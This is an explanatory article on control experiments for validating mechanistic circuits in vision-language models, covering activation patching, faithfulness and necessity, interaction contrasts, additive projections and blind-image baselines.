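# Control conditions for validating mechanistic circuits in vision-language models

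## What a circuit in a vision-language model is, and what a control has to rule out

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text or a score. People use VLMs to ask questions about photographs, charts and scanned documents. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, and in VLMs they look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a given task.

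Most current VLMs are transformers, stacks of layers that carry one vector of numbers for each token (a word, a piece of a word, or a piece of an image). Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector, called the residual stream. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal set of components, where a component is either a whole attention head or a single MLP neuron, at one particular position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is less strict and notes that much of the literature claims only to have found a sufficient set, not the smallest one.

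A circuit for answering questions about images should depend on both the image and the question. The usual evidence for a circuit does not establish this, because a set of components can score well on the standard tests while using only one of the two inputs. A control condition is a further experiment that differs from the main one in one chosen respect, and whose result would differ if some rival explanation were true.

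### How image and text meet

In the usual design, a separate network called the vision encoder divides the image into small squares and turns them into vectors. A projector, often only two layers deep, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting image tokens greatly outnumber the tokens in a typical question. In the original version of a design named DeepStack, one view of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 576 tokens, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026). Some models reduce the number of tokens. Qwen3-VL, for example, compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A few models have no vision encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) gives the example of Gemma 4 12B Unified, which projects pixels straight into tokens that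 each cover a 48 by 48 pixel square.

The image tokens then reach the language model in one of two ways. The dominant one is to insert them into the text sequence, so that the same layers process both. The other keeps the text sequence free of image tokens and adds cross-attention layers, through which text positions look up information in the image. Flamingo, an early large VLM, worked this way. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, write the difference compactly. Let $x_1,\dots,x_T$ be the text tokens, with an image $y_1,\dots,y_N$ placed after text token $K$, and let $\mathrm{MHA}(q \mid k)$ stand for attention in which position $q$ draws on positions $k$. The last text token then computes

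$$\text{insertion: } \mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid x_{1\ldots K}\,y_{1\ldots N}\,x_{K+1\ldots T}), \qquad \text{cross-attention: } \mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid y_{1\ldots N}).$$

In the second case the text also goes through its own text-only attention, and the layer usually adds the two results.

An insertion model updates the image tokens at every layer, so a circuit study can intervene on an image position at any depth. In a standard cross-attention model, the image tokens stay fixed and each cross-attention layer reads the same ones. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained both kinds on the same data and found that image representations changed smoothly from layer to layer under insertion but erratically under cross-attention. In both designs, with ordinary left-to-right attention, image tokens that come before the question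 cannot take in information from it, so the model has to combine the two at text positions after the image.

Qwen3-VL is a mixed case. It inserts image tokens at the start and injects further encoder features at later layers, so swapping the image tokens only at the input still lets the original image's features in at those later layers. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed a separate adapter for each of four model families to run the same experiment on all of them.

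### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on another input, and measuring the change in output. For example, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses inputs that include pictures of a blue banana and a yellow banana, and the question for both could be "What colour is the banana?"

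In the clean run, the model receives the picture of the blue banana and answers "blue", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model receives the picture of the yellow banana with the same question and answers "yellow". In the third run, the researcher uses the yellow banana again, replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the output moves towards "blue", that component carries information that differs between the two pictures and affects the answer.

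To say how far the output has moved, researchers mostly use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. With invented numbers, suppose that "blue" minus "yellow" is +4 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The patch has then recovered

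$$\frac{-1-(-6)}{4-(-6)} = 0.5,$$

or half of the gap.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for two reasons. A component that raises the logits of "blue" and "yellow" equally, because it promotes colour words in general, drops out of the subtraction. And since components add their outputs to the residual stream, the logit difference grows roughly in proportion to what each adds, whereas the same change in logits can shift a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), patches in the text model GPT-2 XL made the last word of the sentence's subject look considerably more important in probability than in logit difference.

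The logit difference has a weakness too, since it can improve when a patch only disrupts the computation. Suppose a patch carries no information about bananas but leaves "blue" and "yellow" with equal scores. The logit difference goes from −6 to 0, which the formula counts as a recovery of 60%, better than the real patch above. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise looking at the individual answers' scores as well.

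Exact patching needs a fresh run for every component on every pair of inputs, which soon becomes unaffordable. Attribution patching is the standard shortcut. It takes the gradient of the output measure $M$ with respect to an activation $a$ (how fast $M$ changes as $a$ changes) and multiplies it by the difference between that activation and its replacement $a'$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a).$$

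Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once, but it assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimates with exact effects in a small text model and found a weak relation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the estimates tending to overstate the effect. The method still recovered known circuits better overall than a slower one based on exact patching, so a rough ranking can be useful even when the individual estimates are poor.

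*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to the non-linear response of the layers after the patched component. It proposes a reliability score, which is the size of the leading term omitted by the linear approximation divided by the size of the estimate. When the score approaches 1, the estimate may have the wrong magnitude or even the wrong sign. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error on GPT-2. All of these tests used text models. The omitted term grows with the square of the change in activation, and swapping a whole photograph may well change activations more than swapping a name does. It therefore seems prudent to use attribution patching in a VLM to draw up a shortlist of components, and to confirm the shortlist with exact patches.

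*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of patching to image-conditioned text. It introduced a causal tracing tool for BLIP, a model in which a question encoder cross-attends to the image and passes its result to an answer decoder. The tool corrupts the image by multiplying noise into all 577 patch embeddings, then restores one internal state at a time. Noise later lost favour, partly because it can fail to remove the answer. On questions about colour, restoring a state did little to recover the answer except in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the decoder.

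Palit and colleagues offered two interpretations: either the image plays no part in the computation until late, or the late layers override what earlier ones contributed. The architecture suggests a third, that a state restored early may be corrupted again before it reaches the output, because every later cross-attention layer attends to the corrupted image. Their experiment also kept the question fixed, so it could show where restoring image information helped but not whether that depended on the question.

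### Faithfulness, sufficiency and necessity

Patching single components suggests candidates. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means disabling those components by zeroing their activations, averaging them over a dataset, or replacing them with activations from another input. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's task performance that survives. Write $m(C)$ for the score (usually the logit difference) with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ for the full model's score and $m(\varnothing)$ for the score when every component is ablated. Then

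$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

In the banana example, the full model scores +4. If the researcher ablates by copying in activations from the yellow-banana run, ablating every component reproduces that run, so $m(\varnothing) = -6$. A circuit that scores +3 on its own has a faithfulness of 9/10. Nikankin and colleagues ablate this way and accept the smallest circuit whose faithfulness exceeds 80%.

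*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation method often change a circuit's faithfulness score a great deal. The averaging method also varies. Nikankin and colleagues compute the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages the numerator and denominator before dividing. With the first method, a prompt on which the full model barely beats the ablated one has a denominator near zero, so its ratio can dominate the average. A score of 1 also doesn't prove that the circuit is complete, because some heads work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can match or beat the full model while missing half of what helps. The most important limitation for a VLM is that faithfulness doesn't distinguish where the information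 came from. If the replacement activations come from an input with a different image and a different question, the score combines the effects of both.

High faithfulness is evidence that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the answer when the rest of the model contributes nothing specific to the input. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, researchers disable it, leave the rest of the model intact and check whether the performance disappears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls this second measure completeness, and a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

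Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Suppose a component C needs both A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone in a clean run ruins the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and breaking A does no harm because B still works. Backup heads in real models are close to the second case, because they take over part of the work when another head fails. One study they cite put the compensation at about 70%, so an ablation can make an important head look minor.

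The first toy circuit is more interesting for VLMs because a step that really combines image and question needs both. If the corrupted input changes both the image and the question, restoring only the image side may have no effect, and the researcher could wrongly discard a component that matters. If only the image changes, the question side is already correct, so the same patch can have an effect.

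Another property, steerability, is easy to mistake for necessity. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, use the term for whether intervening on a set of heads can change the answer. They test steerability by forcing the heads to attend to a chosen region of the image, and necessity by masking the heads so that they cannot attend to the image at all. Intervening on heads can change the answer even when the model does not normally rely on them. In other cases the model needs a set of heads, but those heads cannot redirect the answer alone because other routes are too strong.

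### The rival explanations

Suppose a researcher has a circuit for colour questions with a faithfulness of 0.9, and ablating it destroys performance. These results would fit a circuit that combines the image with the question, but they would also fit at least four other explanations.

The circuit may depend only on the text. If the clean picture had shown a yellow banana, the question alone would have been enough to suggest "yellow", and a circuit that recalls the usual colour of bananas would have looked like one that uses the image. The first control is the blind baseline, which measures performance with the image removed or replaced by an uninformative one. A second control keeps the text fixed, changes the image so that a different answer is correct, and checks whether the circuit's contribution changes too. Comparing the circuit with one for the same task posed entirely in text helps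 separate components that process the image from those that would do the same job without one.

A circuit that reads only the image is harder to notice than one that reads only the text, because the usual patching experiment changes the picture and keeps the question the same. Any component that detects something blue will then show an effect, whatever the question. The control is to keep the picture and change the question. For example, if the picture shows a blue banana on a white plate and the question is about the plate, components that push "blue" just as strongly are responding to the picture regardless of the question. A circuit can pass both this check and the one for text-only circuits without combining image and text, since one part could read the image and another the text, with the model adding their outputs. Two controls address that possibility. The additive baseline is the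 best prediction obtainable by summing a score from the image alone and a score from the text alone. The interaction contrast is the difference between the effect of changing the image under one text and its effect under another.

A control also has to rule out answer bias. A component might favour "yes", or option A, on every input, and it will look useful if that answer is correct for most test items. Patching a component with a constant output changes nothing, because its activation is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, but zeroing it removes the bias and lowers measured performance. Researchers guard against this with counterfactual pairs in which each answer is correct as often as it is wrong, and by shuffling the order of the options. Kadir and Sonntag add a contrast within each item. They steer the same heads once towards the region that holds the right answer and once towards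 a wrong one, keeping the image, prompt and letter order unchanged. They then subtract one result from the other, which cancels the model's standing preference for a letter.

Generic damage is the loss of performance that comes from disturbing the model at all, whatever information the disturbed components carry. It can make a circuit look necessary, since a model with enough broken heads fails at everything, and as the arithmetic above showed, it can also look like recovery. The main control is a layer-matched random set, which has the same number of components in each layer as the circuit under test, chosen at random. Random sets vary, so the comparison needs many of them. Kadir and Sonntag also apply the same mask to a matched pair, where the image shows what the correct option names, and a mismatched pair, where the image shows none of the options. In another version, they replace the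 mismatched pair with a question that the model can answer from its text. Heads that carry evidence from the image should matter on the matched pair and much less on the others.

None of these controls can replace another. A circuit that processes only the question could outperform every random set of components drawn from the same layers, because it carries the information that produces the answer. Comparing it with random components doesn't show which input that information came from.

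## Measuring dependence on image and text together

Calling a circuit multimodal can mean that it uses the image, that it uses both the image and the text, or that it depends on the particular combination of the two. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence.

The model's score $f(i,t)$ on image $i$ and text $t$ could be, for instance, the logit difference between two answers. The model uses the image if, for some text, changing the image changes $f$. It uses both inputs if, for some image, changing the text also changes $f$. It uses their combination if the effect of changing the image depends on the text.

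A model can use both the image and the text without using their combination. For example, one component might raise the score of "red" when the picture contains a lot of red, and another might raise it when the question mentions a fire engine. The score depends on both inputs, but the picture has the same effect on the score whether the question is about the sky or a fire engine. That isn't enough to answer "What colour is the ball?" when the picture shows several objects, because the question determines which part of the picture matters.

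### The interaction contrast

To test for combination, a researcher takes two images and two texts, runs the model on all four pairs, and computes the interaction contrast:

$$C = f(i,t) - f(i',t) - f(i,t') + f(i',t').$$

The first two terms give the effect of changing the image under text $t$. The last two subtract the effect of the same change under $t'$. If $f$ is a sum $g(i) + h(t)$, every part appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so $C = 0$. The converse also holds. If $C$ is zero for every choice of images and texts, then fixing a reference pair $(i_0, t_0)$ and rearranging gives

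$$f(i,t) = f(i,t_0) + f(i_0,t) - f(i_0,t_0),$$

which is an image part plus a text part plus a constant.

Suppose image A shows a red ball and a blue cube, and image B shows a blue ball and a red cube. One question asks for the colour of the ball and the other for the colour of the cube. Let $f$ be the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". The model answers correctly each time, with +4 for A with the ball question and B with the cube question, and −4 for the other two pairs. The contrast is

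$$C = 4 - (-4) - (-4) + 4 = 16.$$

Ablating circuit 1 alone reduces every score to a magnitude of 1 without changing its sign. Component 2 adds 3 to the score when the image is A and subtracts 3 when it is B, regardless of the question. Ablating component 2 alone removes these contributions.

| | A, ball | B, ball | A, cube | B, cube | Image swap, ball question | Image swap, cube question | Contrast |
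|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +4 | −4 | −4 | +4 | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Circuit 1 ablated | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Component 2 ablated | +1 | −1 | −7 | +7 | 2 | −14 | 16 |

Ablating circuit 1 and ablating component 2 both cut the effect of swapping the image from 8 to 2 on the ball question. A researcher who asked only that question could not tell the two apart, and would conclude that each accounts for three quarters of the model's use of the image. On the cube question, ablating circuit 1 also shrinks the swap effect, but ablating component 2 makes it larger. The contrast therefore falls to 4 when circuit 1 is ablated and stays at 16 when component 2 is ablated. Accuracy does not distinguish the two ablations, since the model gets all four pairs right in every row.

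A researcher can also compute the contrast from a circuit's contributions, which are the intact score minus the ablated score in each column. Circuit 1 contributes +3, −3, −3 and +3, which gives a contrast of 12. Component 2 contributes +3, −3, +3 and −3, which gives 0. These contrasts equal the drops in the last column of the table because the contrast only adds and subtracts scores.

The sign of the contrast depends on which image the researcher calls $i$, so swapping the names of the two images changes 16 to −16. Real contrasts can therefore cancel out when averaged over many items unless the researcher names the images by a fixed rule, such as always letting $i$ be the image for which "red" is the right answer under $t$.

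### Experiments that change one input and experiments that change both

Many published patching experiments cover only half of this table. In its banana experiment, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* changes the picture and keeps the question the same. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) instead keeps the same picture, say of a blue strawberry, and changes the prompt so that the model should answer either from the picture or from what it knows about strawberries. It then copies activations from one run to the other and counts how often the top answer flips between "red" and "blue".

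This suits the experiment's purpose, which is to find the components that determine which source the model reports. But a component that pushes towards "red" whenever the prompt asks for prior knowledge would also show an effect, even if it didn't use the picture. Running both prompts on an ordinary red strawberry as well would complete the table. The component would push towards "red" by the same amount there, so its effect would cancel out when the two pictures are compared.

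*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* uses all four cells. Its experiments recolour one object in a photograph from red to blue, then ask about that object (the target question) and about an unchanged object (the control question). The measure is the effect of the recolouring on the target minus its effect on the control, which is the interaction contrast under another name. The test set has 128 edits, two in each of 64 photographs. When the edit was present only in the features that enter Qwen3-VL-8B at its input, 81 of 124 target answers changed to "blue", compared with one control answer.

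A positive difference here means that the target moved more than the control, but the control may have moved too. The paper therefore reports both changes, which seems a good habit for circuit studies too. In the ball-and-cube table, ablating component 2 leaves the contrast at 16, but the four separate scores show that the model changes a great deal.

### The additive projection

Four pairs are enough to test a single swap. To ask how much a model relies on combination across a whole dataset, Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced the empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). It replaces the model's predictions with the closest ones that a sum of an image score and a text score could produce. For a dataset of $N$ image-text pairs, the procedure is:

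1. Run the model on all $N^2$ combinations of an image and a text, including the mismatched ones, and save the logits.
2. For each text, average the logits over all the images.
3. For each image, average the logits over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add the average for its text to the average for its image, and subtract the overall average, which the sum would otherwise count twice.
5. Compare the accuracy of these new predictions with the accuracy of the model.

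With bars for averages, the projected score is

$$\hat f(i,t) = \bar f(\cdot\,,t) + \bar f(i,\cdot) - \bar f(\cdot\,,\cdot).$$

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the model in squared error over all $N^2$ combinations. The sum of the image part and the text part is unique, although a constant can move from one part to the other without changing it.

For the intact model in the ball-and-cube example, every average is $(4-4)/2 = 0$, so the projection is 0 everywhere. An additive model cannot solve this task. The projection stays at 0 after ablating circuit 1, but ablating component 2 changes it to −3 for image A and +3 for image B. So the rest of the model favors "blue" for A and "red" for B, and component 2 cancels this in the intact model.

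With two images and two texts, each score differs from its projection by exactly plus or minus a quarter of the contrast. The size of this difference is 4 for the intact model, 1 without circuit 1 and 4 without component 2. EMAP and the interaction contrast therefore measure the same thing on grids of different sizes.

Comparing accuracies is a coarse way to use EMAP, as Hessel and Lee's worked example happens to show. On three image-text pairs, a model gives logits of −1.3, 3.0 and 0.7 for a yes-or-no task, and the projected values are −0.8, 2.1 and 0.5. All three signs stay the same, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the model is not additive (the contrast for the first two images and texts is 0.6). An interaction lowers EMAP's accuracy only if it is large enough to change answers. For a circuit, the differences between the logits and their projections are more informative.

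The method detects combination when a task requires it. Hessel and Lee generated pairs of random vectors, treated one as the image and the other as the text, and made the label depend on the sign of their dot product. A neural network reached 99.0% accuracy on this task, while its projection reached 53.8%, close to chance. They also tested LXMERT, an early transformer for images and text, on two visual question answering datasets built to require both inputs. Projection lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so the additive part of LXMERT's predictions was also useful. On six of seven other tasks, projection barely lowered performance, so the models' performance on those six depended little on combining image and text.

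EMAP takes a lot of compute in a circuit study, because a sample of 500 pairs requires 250,000 runs and each ablation requires another 250,000. Most of the combinations in an ordinary question-answering dataset also make little sense, such as a question about a ball paired with a picture that has none. A small grid in which every question suits every image avoids both problems.

### Interaction as a second derivative

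Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, start from the same idea, that a model without cross-modal interactions is a sum of an image part and a text part, and turn it into calculus. Let $x_1$ be a piece of one input, such as a word, and $x_2$ a piece of the other, such as a pixel. The model has an interaction between them if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

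Differentiating $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$ with respect to $x_1$ leaves $g'(x_1)$, and differentiating that with respect to $x_2$ gives zero. Squaring the mixed derivative stops positive and negative interactions from cancelling.

In practice, Liang and colleagues work on one image and one text at a time and do not take the expectation. They compute the gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding, sum its entries, and differentiate the sum with respect to every pixel. A large value means that the pixel's effect on the output depends on the word. In one of their examples, the method highlights the birds in a photograph for the word "birds".

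For inputs that vary continuously, the interaction contrast is the integral of this mixed derivative from $x_1$ to $x_1'$ and from $x_2$ to $x_2'$. The derivative only describes tiny changes around one input, and going from "ball" to "cube" isn't a tiny change. The derivative is useful for finding which pixels interact with which word, but the contrast more directly tests a claim about a particular pair of images and questions.

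Liang and colleagues call second derivatives necessary and sufficient for recovering cross-modal interactions. That fails for networks with the ReLU activation function, $\max(0,x)$. Take

$$f = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

This is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either or both are 0, so the contrast between those four points is 1. But the function consists of two flat pieces that meet along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so its mixed derivative is zero everywhere off that line. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that methods based on second derivatives miss every interaction in ReLU networks for this reason. It replaces ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. *SmoothHess* (2023) calls this a common approach.

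The problem could affect one of the results in *MultiViz*. Liang and colleagues found that all the second derivatives were zero in a model of hospital records, and concluded that its cross-modal interactions were negligible. If that model used ReLU layers, the second derivatives would have been zero whether or not the interactions were negligible. The problem is less serious for transformers, because their attention layers use smooth functions.

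*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) computes the interaction between an image patch and a text token without derivatives. It takes the score with both visible, subtracts the scores with only the patch and with only the token visible, and adds the score with neither. This is the interaction contrast again, with "masked" as the alternative value of each input. The method averages it over many random choices of which other patches and tokens stay visible.

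Their examples show that a large positive interaction isn't necessarily a sign of good reasoning. One model answered "orange" to a question about the top of a bottle, but the top was white. The positive interactions outweighed the negative ones, and strong interactions linked the question to irrelevant colourful objects elsewhere in the image. A negative interaction doesn't necessarily mean that the image and text conflict. If each is enough to give the answer, having both helps less than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is negative.

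### The result depends on the output scale

All of these measures treat interaction as a departure from a sum, and whether two effects add up depends on the scale. Suppose the picture contributes +2 or −2 to the logit difference between "red" and "blue", and the text contributes 0 or +4, with no connection between them. The four scores are 2 and −2 under one text, and 6 and 2 under the other. The contrast is

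$$2 - (-2) - 6 + 2 = 0.$$

When the same scores are converted to probabilities of "red" in a choice between the two colours, they become 0.88, 0.12, 1.00 and 0.88, and the contrast is 0.64. The contrast arises because the second text brings the probability so close to 1 that the picture can raise it only slightly further, not because the model has combined the picture and the text.

A change of scale can also alter the verdict on an ablation. The contrasts in the ball-and-cube example look like this on three scales:

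| Scale | Intact model | Circuit 1 ablated | Component 2 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Probability of "red" | 1.93 | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| Final answer (1 for "red", 0 for "blue") | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If we measure the interaction in probabilities, ablating component 2 seems to remove about a quarter of it, although that component's contribution does not depend on the question at all. Neither ablation has any effect on final answers. Probabilities cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the lower limit matters for Kadir and Sonntag's masking contrast, where the drop on mismatched pairs is near zero.

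Real models show such disagreements too. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, the correct answer to the control question was already "blue" for every synthetic image and for 74 of the 128 photograph edits. In those cases, a general push towards "blue" could flip the target answer and leave the control answer unchanged, so the final answers would show a contrast without any selective effect. The paper therefore also computes the contrast on the log-probability of "blue" minus that of "red". For one-token answers this equals the logit difference, because the normalising constant cancels. This measure can detect a push on the control even when its answer stays the same, but subtracting the control's shift from the target's removes a shared push only if both shift by the same amount.

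The opposite also happened when the researchers gave Qwen3-VL the recoloured object only in the features that enter at deeper layers. No answer changed in the 8B or the 32B model, so the contrast in answers was zero. But the target's score moved further towards "blue" than the control's, by 0.69 in the 8B model and 1.30 in the 32B model.

Another of their experiments shows how to use scores to check whether an interaction is real. The researchers changed the orientation of a striped pattern in the deeper-layer features of Qwen3-VL-32B. This switched 20% of target answers when the main image input was sharp, and 81% when it was slightly blurred. The change's average effect on the score also rose, from 8.8 to 27.6. If the main input and the deeper-layer features had just added up, that effect would have stayed the same, and more answers would have switched only because the blur weakened the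 competing evidence. Both sources are visual, but the same check works for an image and a text.

Logit differences are still the best default, though they aren't perfectly additive either. A transformer rescales the final vector according to its size before computing logits, so even unrelated contributions interact slightly.

The choice of questions protects a finding of interaction better than the choice of scale does. Going from image B to image A raises the score of "red" under the ball question and lowers it under the cube question. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores preserves these directions, so the contrast stays positive on every such scale. In Hessel and Lee's analysis of simple logic, an additive model with a threshold on its sum can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one image bit and one text bit. The exceptions are XOR and XNOR, which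 depend on whether the two bits differ or agree. The ball-and-cube task has this form, because "red" is correct for A with the ball or B with the cube. Such a reversal shows that an interaction exists on any order-preserving scale, but a claim about its size, such as that circuit 1 carries three quarters of it, can still depend on the scale.

### Relaying the image and combining it with the question

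If ablating a component makes the contrast vanish, the component may combine the image with the question, or it may only relay one of them to the part of the model that combines them.

In a toy model, component $r$ outputs +1 for image A and −1 for image B, and component $q$ outputs +1 for the ball question and −1 for the cube question. A third component multiplies them, and the model's score is $4rq$, which reproduces the four scores of the intact model. Setting $r$, $q$ or their product to zero makes every score zero, so the contrast falls from 16 to 0 in each case. This ablation therefore doesn't distinguish the multiplying component, the only one that combines image and text, from the other two.

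To tell them apart, the researcher has to compute the contrast on the component's own activation $a$:

$$C_a = a(i,t) - a(i',t) - a(i,t') + a(i',t').$$

This is 0 for $r$, which ignores the question, 0 for $q$, which ignores the image, and 4 for the product. Real activations are vectors, so $C_a$ is a vector too. Its length would include incidental interactions from any non-linear step, so its component along a direction that affects the answer is more relevant. *MultiViz* already allows this kind of measurement, since it can apply its second-derivative measure to an internal feature instead of the network's output.

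A stronger test applies EMAP to activations. Hessel and Lee's proof treats each dimension of a multidimensional output separately, so the same averaging works on an activation vector. A researcher could replace a component's activation with its additive projection, which keeps the separate contributions of the image and the text and removes only their interaction. In the toy model, this would leave $r$ and $q$ unchanged and set the product to 0. If the output contrast disappears, the model was using the interaction in that activation. However, an average of several activations may be a vector the model never produces, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the model in general rather than from removing the interaction.

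A non-zero $C_a$ isn't enough to locate the combining step, because once the model has computed "red", every later component that copies the answer forward will also show a contrast. To find the step, the researcher has to look for a component whose inputs have no contrast but whose output does.

With causal attention, image tokens that come before the question cannot attend to it, so changing only the question gives them an activation contrast of exactly zero. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* found that patching only the image tokens achieved 97 to 101% of the effect of patching the whole sequence in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, but only 70% in Qwen2-VL. With the image first, this shows that most of the colour information was still at the image positions in the patched layer, so the model must have combined it with the question elsewhere.

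*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* adds noise to all the image tokens, restores one component at a time, and describes a component with a large effect as a "critical conduit for visual information". "Conduit" is the right word because a large effect in this experiment is evidence only that the component relays visual information, since the question stays the same throughout, as in the BLIP experiment by Palit and colleagues.

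*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a more detailed picture of the steps between image and answer. Its experiments replace the activation at the last token with one from a run on another input, called the donor. At early layers, this has no effect on the answer. At later layers, the model gives the answer found in the current image at the donor's position in the order of objects, and later still it gives the donor's own answer. At the intermediate stage, the activation therefore seems to carry something like a pointer ("the second object"), which the following layers look up in the current image. The same pattern appeared in every model tested. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the transition occurred in layers 22 to 25 of 36.

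Images A and B differ only in their colours, so a pointer to the ball would be the same for both and its activation contrast would be zero, even though the model had to use both the question and the image to find the ball. Swapping colours detects the step that combines the question with colour, but a researcher would have to swap the objects' positions to detect the step that finds them.

The location can also change with the wording of the prompt. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patched text tokens in an object recognition task. This never switched the top answer to the donor's when the prompt was an open question, but it often did at the middle layers when the prompt listed possible answers. Information about the object had reached the text positions when answers were listed, but apparently not when the question was open. A researcher who locates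 the combining step with one question format should therefore check the location again with another.

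## Checking that the task needs both the image and the text

If the question alone is enough to answer correctly, a circuit that reads only the question can do as well as one that uses the image on tests of faithfulness and necessity and in comparisons with random components. The interaction contrast could still show that the model's score depends on the combination of image and text, but not that the model needs the combination to answer correctly.

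The researcher therefore has to check that the task needs both the image and the text before looking for a circuit. The easiest checks are to remove either input and test what the model can still do.

### Removing the image

Strong models often do well on the blind baseline. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy with the images, and the range for single benchmarks was 60 to 99%. These percentages include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses at random without it would still keep 50/80, or about 63%, of its accuracy.

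*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. Guessing can inflate this count, since five independent guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 76% of the time. The gain in accuracy from adding the image is more useful for choosing a task. It ranged from 1.2 percentage points on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. A circuit for MedXpertQA-MM would probably explain how the model answers from text.

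A low score without the image may only mean that the model declined to answer. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions when the image was missing, while Qwen3-VL-32B refused none. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without their image, but also to 38% of the questions with it. Counting refusals as errors makes a task look more dependent on the image than it is. Circuit researchers can mostly avoid this problem by comparing the model's scores for the candidate answers, which are available even when the model would have refused. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) does this with the two answers SAFE and UNSAFE.

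Without the image, GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the prompt unchanged. The blind run should therefore use exactly the same prompt as the normal run.

Models sometimes score well without the image because of how the questions are formatted. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B reached 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume because the options kept a fixed layout. Shuffling the options removes that cue.

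Testing whether a task needs the image requires removing all of the image's content, because a model can still answer many questions from a damaged image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA answered 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions correctly with the image. Without it, LLaVA always answered "no" and got 50% right. When parts of the image were blacked out at rates of 0.5 and 0.75, it still got 88% and 78% right. A blurred or noisy image can therefore make it look as if the text alone is enough for a task that needs the image. For circuit work, a gray image of the original size seems the best default, because it keeps the number of image tokens the same and every position aligned with the normal run.

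### Replacing the text

The opposite check keeps the image and replaces the question with a neutral placeholder. If the model still gives the right answer, the task doesn't need the question.

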